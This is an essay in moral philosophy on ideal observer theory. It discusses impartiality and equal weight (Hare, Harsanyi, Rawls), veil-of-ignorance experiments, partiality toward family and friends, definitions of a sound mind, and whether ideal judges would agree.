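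Finally, he may give equal interests equal weight, which is what impartiality means in the four conditions. The other three ideas are ways of removing obstacles to impartiality.

Giving each party's interests equal weight does not require treating the parties the same. A court that jailed every accused person for a year, guilty or innocent, would treat them all the same but not as equals. If a tenant stands to lose her home and her landlord a week's rent, an officer who weighs their interests equally will favour the tenant, because she has more at stake.

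### Hare's argument from universal prescriptions

The theory would be stronger if equal weight followed from something every moral judge already accepts. Hare argues in *How to Decide Moral Questions Rationally* that it follows from the meaning of moral words.

On Hare's view, to call an act wrong is to prescribe that people avoid it. The prescription must be universal, covering every case just like this one, whoever is involved. Hare imagines being strong enough to snatch food off other people's plates. He might prescribe that he do so, but not that everyone do so, because that would include cases in which he is the weaker person and has his own food taken.

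Hare argues from universality to equal weight. A universal prescription cannot mention particular individuals, so the person making it cannot exempt himself. He has to prescribe for every position as if he might occupy it. Hare concludes that he must give everyone's preferences equal weight, "strength for strength", and that the prescription he will find most acceptable is the one that satisfies preferences most overall. Suppose a landlord wants his flat back to store furniture, with a preference of strength 3, and the tenant wants to stay, with a preference of strength 8. A landlord who prescribes for both positions will let her stay, because he would lose 8 in her position if she were evicted and only 3 in his own if she stayed. Hare thus derives a form of utilitarianism from a premise he takes from Kant.

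Critics doubt that universality supports his conclusion. Skorupski's (2001) *Three Methods and a Dualism* recounts that the Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick noticed, long before Frankena, that an egoist can universalise. A racist can also universalise, using a principle that mentions no individual. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes one who believes that the well-being of one race matters more, thinks this is objectively correct, and holds that everyone should agree, including the people it harms.

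Hare's test is harder to pass than this, because the racist must also prescribe for cases in which he belongs to the other race, and few racists would prescribe the same thing for those. But if a judgment has to be acceptable from every position, hardly any will pass, since a convicted burglar may well reject his sentence. Hare avoids this by adding up preferences, so that stronger or more numerous ones can outweigh the burglar's. This works only if the person judging cares as much about what he would want in another position as about what he wants now. A landlord might say, "If I were the tenant I would want to stay, but I am not, and I don't care," and it is hard to find a contradiction in that.

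Hare answers that concern for others is part of the concept of morality, so the landlord is no longer making a moral judgment. Gewirth (1972), in *Moral Rationality*, had already objected to this kind of move. He argues that the egalitarian point of view is one morality among several, and that the inegalitarian moralities of Aristotle and Nietzsche also serve their adherents as supreme guides to life. If "moral" means "egalitarian" by definition, someone can still ask why anyone should be moral in that sense. Gewirth denies that equality is self-evident, but he believes that an argument can justify it and offers one.

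Gewirth's objection seems right. If so, giving equal weight to each party's interests is itself a moral commitment, and impartiality, one of the theory's four conditions, is not morally neutral. The theory restricts the judge's information to non-moral facts to avoid assuming what it is meant to justify, but requiring impartiality still introduces a moral assumption.

### Harsanyi's equal chance

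The economist John Harsanyi derived utilitarianism from a choice under uncertainty. He asked which of two social systems a person would choose if they had an equal chance of occupying each position in whichever system they chose. Even an entirely selfish person making this choice would care about every position, because they might end up in any of them.

Let n be the number of people, and let U1 stand for the utility of the first person, U2 for that of the second, and so on up to Un. Utility is a measure of how well a person's preferences are satisfied. The chance of being any one person is 1/n, so the chooser's expected utility is

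W = (1/n)(U1 + ... + Un).

Harsanyi measures how good a system is by W, the average utility in it. The formula gives everyone equal weight by multiplying each person's utility by the same fraction. If the number of people is fixed, the system with the highest average also has the highest total, so Harsanyi and Hare agree on which system to choose.

Suppose policy X gives three people utilities of 9, 9 and 0, and policy Y gives each of them 5. The average is 6 under X and 5 under Y, so Harsanyi's chooser prefers X.

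This calculation assumes that we can compare one person's utility with another's. Suppose we measured the third person's utility in units half the size, which would double all her numbers. X would still give 9, 9 and 0, but Y would now give 5, 5 and 10, and its average would rise to about 6.7. Y would then rank above X, although nobody's life had changed. Harsanyi must therefore assume that there is a fact about whether one person's unit of utility is as large as another's. People make rough comparisons whenever they judge that a broken leg is worse for one person than a stubbed toe is for someone else, but it is much less clear that such comparisons can be exact.

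Rawls used a similar thought experiment in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) and reached a different conclusion. His choosers are behind a "veil of ignorance", where they know general facts about the world but not who they are, their place in society or what they value in life. Rawls argued that they would first guarantee everyone equal basic liberties and then allow social and economic inequalities only where these benefit the worst-off. By the second of these principles, we would choose Y over X, because the worst-off person gets 5 under Y and nothing under X.

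The disagreement is partly about risk. *Cultural theory and political philosophy* traces Rawls's conclusion to an assumption that people behind the veil will play safe, and attributes this caution to pessimism and a dislike of risk and unknown odds. If so, someone more willing to take risks would have no reason to agree. But Rawls's rule also has a defence that does not depend on attitudes to risk. People at the bottom can accept an inequality that makes them better off than they would be without it, whereas the third person under X has to accept getting nothing so that two others can have 9.

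The numbers in Harsanyi's formula measure utility, not income. An extra £100 benefits a person who has nothing far more than a rich one, and converting money into utility accounts for this. Many people who feel that X is unfair may be thinking of 9, 9 and 0 as sums of money. The dispute with Rawls remains only if X still has the higher average after the conversion.

The disagreement does remain in some cases, and the idea of equal weight cannot settle it. Neither rule depends on which person gets which amount. If the three people swapped places under X, Harsanyi would still calculate an average of 6 and Rawls would still find someone with nothing. As Skorupski points out, impartialism by itself implies only that everyone has reason to promote the good of any individual. It does not specify how to combine the good of different individuals into an overall good, and there are many plausible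 ways to do so. For example, a judge might set a minimum of 3 for everyone and then maximise the average. This judge would choose a third policy, which gives 8, 6 and 3, over both X and Y.

The philosopher John Taurek rejected adding together different people's good. If a lifeguard can save either one drowning person or five others, he thought she should toss a coin, because this gives each of the six an equal chance of being saved. Harsanyi's chooser, who is equally likely to be any of the six, would want her to save the five, because the chooser's chance of living would then be five in six, compared with one in two under a coin toss. Taurek and Harsanyi can both claim to show everyone equal respect.

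### Who counts as a party?

A judge also has to decide whose interests to count. Suppose the two policies affect a fourth individual, who gets 0 under X and 5 under Y. The average under X falls to 4.5 while the average under Y stays at 5, so Y now ranks higher under Harsanyi's formula. A judge who leaves out the fourth individual can be impartial among the other three and still choose X.

The fourth individual might be a foreigner. Sen calls impartiality "closed" if it covers only a fixed group and "open" if it also takes in the views of outsiders. He objects that Rawls's veil is closed, because the people behind it know they are choosing for their own society, and nothing in the procedure corrects prejudices they all share. Rawls proposed a second veil, behind which representatives of different societies would agree on rules for international relations. This gives foreigners some protection,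 but each society still settles its internal affairs without hearing from outsiders.

One of the parties might not be born yet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that we no doubt have some obligations to future people, but leaves open whether their needs make claims as strong as those of people alive now. A policy can also affect how many people there will be, so a judge who gives everyone equal weight still has to choose between average and total utility. Ten people with a utility of 6 each have a higher average than twenty people with a utility of 4 each, but a lower total, 60 against 80.

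If the fourth individual is a pig, many people would leave it out because it is not human. Some philosophers reply that we would object to killing and eating a human with a severe cognitive disability who was no more intelligent than a pig. They argue that if intelligence does not explain the difference, only species does. Peter Singer compares favouring a species with favouring an ethnic group. T. M. Scanlon disagrees. He thinks our relation to other people gives us a reason to make our actions justifiable to anyone "of human born", and that it is not prejudice to recognise that this particular reason does not extend to other animals.

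The phrase "equal weight to equal interests" seems to favour Singer, since a pig has an interest in not being in pain. It doesn't follow that animals have every interest that people have. An antelope has no interest in voting, for example, so refusing it a vote doesn't wrong it. A fully informed judge would know a good deal about what pigs feel, but he would still need a moral view about whether their feelings count before he could weigh them.

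### What people choose behind a veil

Psychologists have tested how people's moral judgments change if they first reason as though they did not know which of the people affected they would be. *Veil-of-ignorance reasoning favors the greater good* (Huang, Greene and Bazerman, 2019) reports seven experiments with over 6,000 participants. In the basic design, one group first imagined having an equal chance of being each person affected by a dilemma and said what they would selfishly want, then gave a moral judgment about the ordinary version. A control group gave only the moral judgment.

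In one dilemma, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pushes a man off a footbridge into its path. A person with an equal chance of being any of the six has a five in six chance of living if someone pushes the man, and a one in six chance otherwise. Participants who had thought about these odds were more likely to approve of pushing him. Huang and colleagues found similar effects in a medical dilemma, in a real donation to one of two charities, and in judgments about whether a self-driving car should sacrifice its passenger to save more pedestrians.

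The exercise also makes people do arithmetic and consider other points of view, which might have produced the shift without any impartiality. An experiment with 735 participants tested this using a scenario in which a car could save either its one passenger or nine pedestrians. The veil group imagined having a one in ten chance of being the passenger, and the control group imagined a nine in ten chance. Both groups had to think about probabilities and perspectives, but only the veil group imagined an equal chance of being each person. The veil group was more willing to sacrifice the passenger, which is fairly good evidence that the equal chances made the difference.

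The team followed this up during the COVID-19 pandemic. In *Veil-of-Ignorance Reasoning Mitigates Self-Serving Bias*, Huang, Bernhard and colleagues asked whether a hospital's last ventilator should go to a 65-year-old or to a 25-year-old who arrived just afterwards. Either would live to 80 if saved. Veil-of-ignorance reasoning shifted judgments towards saving the younger patient in a study of 414 people and again in a replication with 1,276. Older participants had opposed giving priority to the young, and the exercise reversed this. Several of the same researchers ran both projects, so the replication is not independent of the original work.

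In *Redirecting Rawlsian Reasoning Toward the Greater Good*, Greene, Huang and Bazerman argue that these findings support consequentialist approaches to ethics, which judge acts by their results. The evidence doesn't show this, because the experimenters told participants that they had equal chances of being each person affected and asked what they would selfishly want. That is Harsanyi's thought experiment, and it makes his answer likely. His answer also doesn't conflict with Rawls's in these dilemmas. In the footbridge case somebody dies whichever option is chosen, so a rule that favours the worst-off favours neither option. In the ventilator case the worst outcome is to die at 25, so that rule would also save the younger patient.

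*Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles of justice* (Weidinger, McKee and colleagues, 2023) tested the two predictions against each other in five online studies with 2,508 participants, of whom 2,101 remained after exclusions. Each participant joined a group of four that harvested trees for a cash bonus, on fields that ranged from sparse to dense. The other three members were computer programs, though in most of the studies participants believed they were playing with people. The participant chose a principle for an AI assistant, which was to help either the members with the worst fields or those with the best, where it could collect the most trees overall. Only some participants knew which field was theirs when they chose.

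In the first study, the odds of choosing to help the worst-off were 9.3 times as high behind the veil, though this estimate is very imprecise (95 per cent confidence interval 2.7 to 37.6). The ratios were 2.6 and 2.2 in two larger studies, with 890 and 891 recruits, and 4.5 in a fourth, in which participants knew that the rest of the group were programs. In the fifth, the researchers replaced the descriptions of the principles with the labels "Principle A" and "Principle B", and they found no significant effect. The wording may therefore explain part of the earlier effect, since one description mentioned the "most disadvantaged" players.

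After the harvest, participants received a new field at random and chose again, now knowing which field they had. In the second study, some participants would have earned more by switching their choice. Among those who had first chosen to help the worst-off, 66 per cent of the veil group and 30 per cent of the control group repeated their choice. Among those who had first chosen the largest harvest, 29 per cent of the veil group and 33 per cent of the control group did so.

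Weidinger and colleagues also asked participants to explain their choices. In the first study, mentions of fairness accounted for 51.2 per cent of the variation in what people chose behind the veil, and attitudes to risk for 6.5 per cent. This counts against the view that people help the worst-off only to limit their own risk. But participants gave their explanations after choosing, so some may have been justifying choices made for other reasons.

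In this setting, most people behind the veil chose as Rawls predicted. But they had only two options, and some earlier laboratory studies found support for combining a guaranteed minimum with maximisation. The experiments also cannot show which rule is correct. A supporter of Harsanyi can say that the participants were too cautious, or that they treated trees as if they were utility.

### Friends and family

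In 1793 William Godwin imagined a fire in which a rescuer can save only one of two people, Archbishop Fénelon or a chambermaid. Godwin would save Fénelon, whose books would benefit thousands of readers. He would do so even if the chambermaid were his mother, and he asked what magic there is in the word "my" that could change the answer.

Most people find it monstrous to give a stranger's interests the same weight as those of one's own child. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, John Cottingham is among the philosophers who hold that some partiality is morally admirable and perhaps even required. On this view, common sense demands impartiality mainly from people in special roles, such as judges and umpires, and a parent who regarded his own child as merely one among millions would be failing as a parent.

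Bernard Williams went further and seems to have thought that a man makes a moral mistake if he even considers sacrificing his wife for the sake of impersonal justice. He also argued that some of a person's projects and attachments are part of who they are, and that someone who gives these up, even because morality demands it, may be left with no reason to be moral or to go on living.

The usual reply is that an impartial judge can approve of rules that tell people to be partial. Children probably do better if each has a devoted parent than if all adults divide their attention equally among all children. A judge who gives every child's interests equal weight will therefore approve of devoted parents, without favouring any child over another. Brad Hooker adds that people can apply such a rule impartially or not. A social worker who enforces parents' duties against strangers but excuses her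 friends applies the rule with bias, even though the rule itself requires partiality.

Hare makes a similar division within each person's thinking. At the intuitive level, people follow the convictions they grew up with, including loyalty to their families. At the critical level, when they have time to reflect, they ask which convictions would be best for people to have. Since people lack the superhuman knowledge and reasoning of what Hare calls an archangel, he thinks they should normally act on these convictions rather than calculate which act would be best.

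This reply removes any contradiction between the four conditions and ordinary love, because the conditions apply to a person when judging, not to everything that person does. The housing officer may spend his salary on his own children, but he may not let his cousin off the rent. Some partialists remain unconvinced because they think a mother's devotion is admirable in itself, whether or not a rule that permits it benefits children in general. The impartialist can answer that the rule need not be her motive. She can act out of love for her child, and the rule explains why it is right for her to love the child. The two sides still disagree about whether her love needs such an explanation.

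The reply also does not show that people may be as partial as they now are. Singer argues that people in rich countries can prevent deaths from hunger and disease by donating money. A judge who gave a stranger's child equal weight might approve of parents who feed and comfort their own children first, but disapprove of parents who spend money on riding lessons when it would have saved a life. Defenders of the two-level view often suggest that impartial rules would leave family life largely as it is, but whether they would depends on how much good the money would do elsewhere.

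Friendship can also affect what people believe. Simon Keller and Sarah Stroud argue that friendship requires us to resist thinking badly of our friends. If a friend seems to have cheated a business partner, for example, we look harder for an innocent explanation than we would for a stranger, and we are less likely to conclude that the person is dishonest. If Keller and Stroud are right, someone who judges a friend's conduct may fail the condition of sound inference by being a good friend, even if she sincerely tries to give everyone's interests equal weight.

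## What counts as a sound mind, and who decides?

Firth relies on the word "normal" to exclude an observer who pictures other people's suffering vividly and enjoys it. But calling a mind "normal" or sound can mean at least three things: that the judge has no mental disorder, that no passing disturbance such as rage, grief or exhaustion is distorting his judgment, or that he has ordinary human feelings.

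Three housing officers show the difference. One has a phobia of lifts but judges as well as anyone. Another has no disorder but hasn't slept for two nights, and signs eviction orders just to clear his desk. The third is healthy and well rested, and understands exactly what eviction would do to the tenant, but does not care.

### Disorder, disturbance and ordinary feeling

A ban on judges with a mental disorder would exclude the officer with the phobia for no good reason. Freyenhagen and O'Shea make a similar point in *Hidden Substance* about the legal capacity to make decisions. Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, which covers England and Wales, capacity depends on whether a person can understand, retain, and use or weigh the information needed for a particular decision, and then communicate a choice. Someone may be able to decide what to eat but not whether to take antipsychotic medication,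 so a diagnosis alone does not determine whether they can make a given decision.

Diagnosis also depends on values. Freyenhagen and O'Shea quote the World Health Organization's manual, the ICD-10, which lists "undue preoccupation with productivity" among the signs of one personality disorder. Someone has to decide how much preoccupation is undue, and people with this disorder typically see nothing wrong with their behaviour.

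Edwards (1981), in *Mental Health as Rational Autonomy*, defines mental illness much more narrowly, as an extreme and prolonged inability to know and deal with oneself and one's surroundings in a rational and autonomous way. On his view, a moment of confusion is no more a mental illness than a single sneeze is a respiratory disease. He keeps the definition narrow because a psychiatric label can lead people to lose jobs, housing and others' trust. This is a good reason for psychiatrists to be cautious, but the officer who hasn't slept should not be signing eviction orders, even though he is not ill by this definition.

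Brandt's qualified attitude method needs a test of whether a passing disturbance, meaning a temporary abnormal state of mind, caused the attitude. The person's medical history matters only as evidence of that. A judge in mourning may decide a parking dispute well if his grief does not affect the decision. One practical test is to wait and see whether the attitude outlasts the disturbance. This test is imperfect, because an officer who visits a freezing flat may feel less strongly a week later only because he has stopped picturing it.

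Firth used "dispassionate" narrowly, to mean that the observer cannot feel emotions directed at particular individuals as such, like jealousy or personal hatred. This requirement overlaps with impartiality and allows anger at cruelty in general. It doesn't exclude the officer who doesn't mind what happens to the tenant. To exclude that officer, Firth needs "normal" to mean that the observer has ordinary human feelings.

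The definition of an ideal observer does not need a sanity condition to exclude delusions, because full information already rules them out. Freyenhagen and O'Shea describe a man, based on real patients, who believes that he is God and refuses treatment for diabetes because an immortal being cannot die of a disease. His reasoning is consistent, but he is wrong about a basic fact, and an omniscient observer would not be. The remaining purpose of the sanity condition is to rule out the wrong feelings and values, which is harder.

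### The dilemma

It is hard to say which feelings and values are wrong without assuming the moral conclusions that the ideal judge is supposed to justify. If a sound mind includes the ability to judge rightly, the theory is circular, because an act is wrong if a judge of sound mind would disapprove of it, and a judge is of sound mind only if he can recognise which acts are wrong. If a sound mind doesn't include this ability, a calm, informed and impartial judge may care about the wrong things and still meet the theory's conditions.

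*Sanity and the Metaphysics of Responsibility* (Wolf 1987) gives the clearest account of sanity as including the ability to recognise values. Some philosophers hold that people are responsible for what they do if their actions express their "real self", meaning the values they endorse on reflection. Susan Wolf's counterexample is JoJo, the son of a brutal dictator, who grows up at his father's side, adopts his values and later has people imprisoned or tortured on a whim. Nobody forces him, and he approves of his own desires when he reflects on them. Wolf thinks he is still not responsible, because his upbringing has left him unable to see that what he does is wrong. She concludes that responsibility also requires sanity, which she describes as the ability to "cognitively and normatively understand and appreciate the world for what it is".

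Many people may not share her view of JoJo. *Insanity, Deep Selves, and Moral Responsibility* (2010) reports that experimental data on ordinary intuitions do not seem to support it. This weakens her argument about responsibility, which starts from an intuition she thinks everyone shares. But her definition of sanity could be useful even if people blame JoJo.

Wolf's theory is not circular, because she doesn't define right and wrong by the reactions of sane people. She can assume that torture is wrong and ask whether JoJo can know it. An ideal observer theorist who borrowed her definition of sanity would have no such independent standard.

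P. Eddy Wilson tried to define sanity without a theory of right and wrong by replacing Wolf's requirement with Edwards's list of seven marks of rationality. Six of these are choosing effective means to one's ends, avoiding contradictions, respecting evidence, being able to give reasons, thinking clearly, and being fair-minded in adopting beliefs. The seventh is having values that one adopted, or would adopt, in conditions of "freedom, enlightenment, and impartiality". JoJo counts as sane by Wilson's standard, so we can blame him.

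Fields (1996), in *Commentary on "Sanity and Irresponsibility"*, replies that the list is not morally neutral either. Impartiality seems to include impartiality between oneself and others, which is part of utilitarianism and Kant's ethics but incompatible with egoism. Wilson also appeals to value pluralism, the view that there are several good ways to live, each with its own virtues. Fields answers that pluralists mean only morally acceptable ways of living, so they too presuppose a standard of right and wrong. Both criticisms seem correct. In any case, the seventh mark would be little help to a theory that already lists information and impartiality as separate conditions. Edwards thought it so hard to apply that nobody should use it to diagnose insanity.

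If a definition of a sound mind leaves out values, some strange judges will meet it. Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pains and pleasures in the usual way, except that he never cares about any that will fall on a Tuesday. Suppose a moral judge has this attitude to everyone's pains and pleasures. He would approve of moving a patient's operation from Monday to Tuesday so that the hospital could save money on anaesthetic. He knows exactly how much it would hurt, he is calm, and he would accept the same treatment for himself.

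A defender may answer that this judge isn't impartial, because an interest in avoiding pain on Tuesday is equal to an interest in avoiding the same pain on Monday. Almost everyone would agree that the two interests are equal, but impartiality as defined here only rules out giving an interest more or less weight because of *who* has it. That the day makes no difference either is a further claim about what matters, and the judge rejects it without making any mistake about the facts.

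Freyenhagen and O'Shea reach a similar result with a more realistic case. Lucy, a fictional patient whose story draws on interviews with people who have anorexia, is dangerously underweight and would rather die than gain weight. Freyenhagen and O'Shea try four tests of competence that do not impose anyone else's values on her. Her desires do not obviously contradict one another. Her commitment to thinness is a lasting part of her identity. She might still endorse that commitment if she learned that it began as a reaction to overbearing parents. She may be unable to choose otherwise, but Martin Luther reportedly said the same of himself when he refused to renounce his writings, and few people think his conviction made him incompetent.

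Lucy also doubts that she is as ill as her doctors say. Full information would correct that mistake, but it might not change her preference for death over weight gain. Freyenhagen and O'Shea conclude that any test that finds her incompetent has to appeal to values she doesn't accept. They favour Paul Benson's approach, which requires a person's abilities to perceive, reason and be motivated to connect in the right way with what is really valuable. Someone with these abilities can still make an unwise decision, but someone whose evaluations are systematically distorted lacks them. A court can use this standard because it isn't trying to find out what is valuable from the patient's choices. But a theory that defines what is right by the choices of competent judges would be circular if it used the same standard.

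We could avoid both problems by requiring feelings that we can describe without moral words. One option is to require the judge to feel whatever most people feel. This isn't circular, but it makes morality depend on how common a feeling is. If most people came to enjoy public executions, the normal judge would enjoy them too. Edwards adds that a trait doesn't become a defect just by being rare, since genius and moral leadership are also rare. We could instead require particular feelings, such as sympathy. This isn't circular either, but deciding which feelings to require is a moral choice.

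### Which capacities does moral judgment need?

Psychologists have studied whether people who lack certain feelings can still make moral judgments. Much of this research uses the distinction between moral and conventional rules. From an early age, most children say that hitting someone would be wrong even if the teacher allowed it, but that talking in class would be fine with the teacher's permission.

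Blair (1995), in *A Cognitive Developmental Approach to Morality*, gave this test to ten psychopaths, who typically show little guilt or empathy, and ten other patients in British high-security hospitals. A standard checklist of traits determined who counted as a psychopath. Some of the stories were about children who hurt others or damaged property, and the rest were about children who broke school rules. Patients said whether each act was wrong, how serious it was, why it was wrong, and whether it would still be wrong if the teacher permitted it. The other patients distinguished the two kinds of act, but the psychopaths largely did not. The psychopaths also mentioned the victim's welfare less often when explaining why an act was wrong.

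Surprisingly, the psychopaths tended to say that every act they were asked about was wrong, even with the teacher's permission, rather than treating hitting as a mere breach of school rules. Blair suggested that they wanted to show the hospital that they had reformed. If so, we can learn little from their answers about whether they could distinguish moral wrongs from mere rule-breaking.

In *Can Psychopathic Offenders Discern Moral Wrongs?*, Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl (2012) designed a version in which this strategy would fail. They gave 109 prisoners descriptions of sixteen acts and told them that other people had classed eight as morally wrong. The prisoners had to say which acts would be wrong even if there were no rules against them, so anyone who condemned everything would get half the answers wrong. Total psychopathy scores did not predict how well the prisoners did, but IQ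 and some components of the psychopathy score did. Aharoni and colleagues concluded that there was not enough evidence to say that psychopaths cannot know what is morally wrong.

Their design has its own weakness, because a prisoner could do well by predicting what other people think, much as an atheist can say which acts a church regards as sins. The moral/conventional test is also open to question. Kelly, Stich and colleagues (2007), in *Harm, Affect, and the Moral/Conventional Distinction*, asked people about whipping a sailor as punishment. Many more accepted it when the story was set three hundred years ago and whipping was legal. If ordinary adults sometimes let authority decide whether a harm is wrong, doing so cannot show that a person is unable to make moral judgments.

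More experiments of this kind may not settle the issue, because philosophers could agree about every result and still disagree about whether someone is making a moral judgment. Kauppinen (2007), in *Essays in Philosophical Moral Psychology*, argues that experiments can show what happens in people's minds when they call something wrong, but that we must first know what counts as a moral judgment. Suppose a psychopath classifies all sixteen acts correctly and feels nothing about any of them. Some philosophers would say he knows right from wrong but doesn't care. Others would say he doesn't really judge anything to be wrong, because a sincere moral judgment involves some motivation or readiness to feel guilt.

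Brain damage provides another kind of evidence. *Damage to the Prefrontal Cortex Increases Utilitarian Moral Judgements* (Koenigs and colleagues, 2007) compared six patients who had damage on both sides of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex with twelve people who had damage elsewhere in the brain and twelve who had none. The ventromedial prefrontal cortex lies behind the forehead and helps produce emotions such as guilt and compassion. The six patients still had normal general intelligence and knew the usual social norms.

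All the participants judged fifty scenarios. The groups gave similar answers to most, including those in which someone does serious harm for a selfish reason. They differed on dilemmas in which a person must do something terrible to prevent more deaths, such as smothering a crying baby so that soldiers do not find and kill a group in hiding. The six patients approved of such acts considerably more often than the other participants did.

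Kahane and Shackel (2008), in *Do Abnormal Responses Show Utilitarian Bias?*, objected that many of the dilemmas did not clearly set a utilitarian option against a non-utilitarian one, so the label "utilitarian" may be misleading. Six patients are also too few to show much about how common the pattern is. Even if the finding is sound, it does not show whose judgment is distorted. An opponent of utilitarianism can say that only someone with brain damage would approve of smothering the baby, while a utilitarian can say that horror clouds everyone else's judgment.

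In *Damage to Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Impairs Judgment of Harmful Intent* (2010), Young and colleagues later found that such patients also judge failed attempts to harm more leniently than other people do, and are more willing to call an attempted murder permissible. Most people will take this as a sign of faulty judgment, but that is a moral criticism, so a theory that needs a neutral test of sanity can't use it. A card game played for money provides some neutral evidence. In *Insensitivity to Future Consequences Following Damage to Human Prefrontal Cortex* (1994), Bechara and colleagues found that patients with this kind of damage kept choosing the packs that lost them money over time. The patients failed by their own standards, because they were trying to win. This doesn't show that such patients were wrong about the baby, since that scenario states the consequences and doesn't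 require anyone to learn from repeated losses.

### Should the judge have passions?

Philosophers disagree about whether an ideal judge should be dispassionate. Jonathan Harrison's Ideal Moral Reaction Theory, a relative of Firth's theory, requires the being who has the ideal reaction to be dispassionate. Rankin's *A Substantive Revision to Firth's Ideal Observer Theory* (2010) argues that this being should be passionate, because passion motivates action and keeps ethical decisions within human grasp.

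Her point about motivation is not decisive, because the ideal observer does not have to act. A housing officer has to care enough to act on the verdict, but his motive need not come from the observer. Her point about human understanding is more persuasive, because people would have little basis for predicting the observer's reactions if it had no feelings like theirs.

The two sides may partly be talking about different things. Nobody wants a judge who is enraged at the defendant, and a judge who cared about nothing would have no reason to prefer one outcome to another. Firth uses "dispassionate" in a sense that rules out personal hatred but doesn't require indifference. The two sides still disagree about whether the theory must also say what the observer cares about.

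Firth thought the ideal observer did not need love or compassion, and he left them off his list of its traits. Campbell disagrees and requires the observer to be benevolent, which means caring impartially about the welfare of conscious creatures for its own sake. He also replaces Firth's "otherwise normal" with "otherwise minimal", so that the observer has the simplest psychology that knowledge, rationality and benevolence allow. This observer can't take pleasure in suffering or ignore pain on Tuesdays, and Campbell doesn't have to explain what a normal person is like.

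Campbell's solution is clearer than Firth's, but the feelings he chooses for the observer largely determine its verdicts. An observer who cares only about welfare will not care about keeping promises, or giving people what they deserve, except where this makes someone's life go better. So Campbell arrives at a form of utilitarianism. He even accepts what Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion, that a large enough population with lives barely worth living would be better than a smaller population of very happy people. Someone who thinks justice matters in its own right could instead give the observer a sense of justice and get different verdicts, though neither observer would be ignorant, illogical or ill.

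### When "insane" means "disagrees with us"

If people can't agree on what a sound mind is, they may conclude that anyone who rejects their moral views lacks one. The Soviet authorities did this to Petro Grigorenko, a Red Army general who campaigned for the right of the Crimean Tatars to return to the homeland from which Stalin had deported them. The police arrested him in Tashkent in May 1969. In August, a commission of psychiatrists there found no sign of mental illness. In November, a second commission at the Serbsky Institute in Moscow declared him insane and counted his "reformist ideas" among the symptoms of a paranoid condition. The state kept him in psychiatric hospitals until 1974. American psychiatrists who examined him a few years later, after he had left the Soviet Union, also found no mental illness.

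Such misuse has also occurred outside dictatorships. Edwards mentions attempts in the United States to have Mary Baker Eddy, the founder of Christian Science, declared insane because of her religion. He also notes that the American Psychiatric Association's 1968 manual still listed homosexuality as a mental disorder.

People can dismiss an opponent's moral judgment without claiming that she is mentally ill. In *Situating Moral Justification*, Jaggar and Tobin (2013) describe how people with more social power can discredit others in a moral dispute by ridiculing them, refusing to understand them, or insisting on a style of argument in which they have no practice. A tenant who is about to lose her home and shouts at a hearing may seem "unreasonable" next to a landlord's lawyer who speaks quietly. A requirement to be calm is therefore easier for people with less at stake to meet.

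An obvious remedy is to call someone's mind unsound only if we could identify the defect without knowing the person's verdict. Edwards suggests something close to this when he says that rationality concerns "how we know, not ... what we know". He would not call a Christian Scientist ill for believing that a miracle healed a broken bone if the X-ray no longer shows a fracture, but he would question the sanity of someone who insisted the bone had healed while the X-ray still showed the break.

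The remedy works well for temporary disturbances. We don't need to ask whom an officer evicted to find out that he has not slept for two nights, and we can show that exhausted people make more mistakes in arithmetic and memory, where nobody disputes the right answers. The remedy would also have protected Grigorenko. It would have excluded his opinions about the Tatars and the Soviet state, which were the most important symptom in the Moscow commission's case, and the Tashkent commission had already found him sane.

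But words such as "excessive", "rigid" and "unrealistic" can reintroduce a judgment of the person's views. A psychiatrist who calls a dissident rigid may believe he is describing how the man thinks, when he is reacting to the man's refusal to accept official policy. Freyenhagen and O'Shea cite the argument that Soviet psychiatry was open to political abuse because people failed to recognise how far Soviet values influenced clinical judgment. People can also apply a fair test unfairly, by checking how well their opponents slept but never checking their allies. Anyone who uses the remedy should therefore say what observation would count as rigidity in someone who agrees with them, and then test both sides.

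Even a fair test of sanity will exclude only some of the judges people want to exclude. The judge who ignores pain on Tuesdays sleeps well, reasons well and doesn't gamble away his money. We object to him only because of what he cares about. Under the remedy, we can't use that as proof of an unsound mind, and the same rule protects Grigorenko. We can still say that the judge is wrong, but we have to argue that pain matters on every day of the week instead of diagnosing him.

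Courts and hospitals do not always have this option, because they may have to decide within hours whether to treat someone like Lucy against her will. Freyenhagen and O'Shea accept that courts and hospitals will sometimes have to impose values that the patient rejects. They want the people who set the standards to state those values openly, let the public challenge them, and give extra weight to the views of people who have had mental disorders and those who care for them. Because of psychiatry's history, they also want a very high threshold for treating people without consent, even people who lack capacity.

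## Would judges who meet the conditions agree?

Actual moral disagreement does not refute the theory. The ancient sceptic Sextus Empiricus concluded that "there is nothing by nature good or bad" because one person thinks good what another thinks bad (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement*, 2021). A defender of the four conditions can reply that at least one of those people was ignorant, illogical, biased or disturbed. But this reply works only if judges without these faults would agree, which philosophers call convergence.

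Firth's analysis requires all ideal observers to agree, because by "any ideal observer" it means every possible one. Suppose a man who is dying in great pain asks his doctor for a fatal injection. If every possible observer except one would approve, the injection is neither right nor wrong on this analysis, because the observers don't all approve or all disapprove. Firth can't go by the majority, because the observers are imaginary and nobody can count them.

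A critic therefore only has to describe a possible dissenter who meets every condition, not find a real one. Followers of Harsanyi and followers of Rawls are obvious candidates, since both groups give everyone equal weight but rank the same distributions differently.

### The exchange of 1955

Brandt put this objection to Firth in 1955, in an exchange that Jaśtal (2007) reconstructs in *Teoria idealnego obserwatora a problem relatywizmu*. Brandt argued that nothing in Firth's description of the observer guarantees that all observers would react alike. Two people from different cultures might know the same facts and have equally little at stake, and one might still approve of what the other condemned. Brandt thought findings in anthropology and psychology supported him.

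Firth replied that no anthropological findings could prove that judges who meet the conditions would disagree. When two peoples disagree about a practice, one of them may lack a relevant fact, have an interest in the matter, or fail to understand what someone else is feeling. Nobody can rule out that such faults explain the whole disagreement.

Jaśtal thinks Firth also relied on the psychological assumption that two observers with the same knowledge, impartiality and power to imagine what others feel will share any other traits that affect their moral reactions. For example, an observer with a normal human psychology must have some fear of pain and of death, and the balance between them will probably affect how it reacts to the doctor's injection. Firth's list of qualities doesn't mention either fear. On his assumption, two such observers would both fear death to the degree that is fitting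 for a human being.

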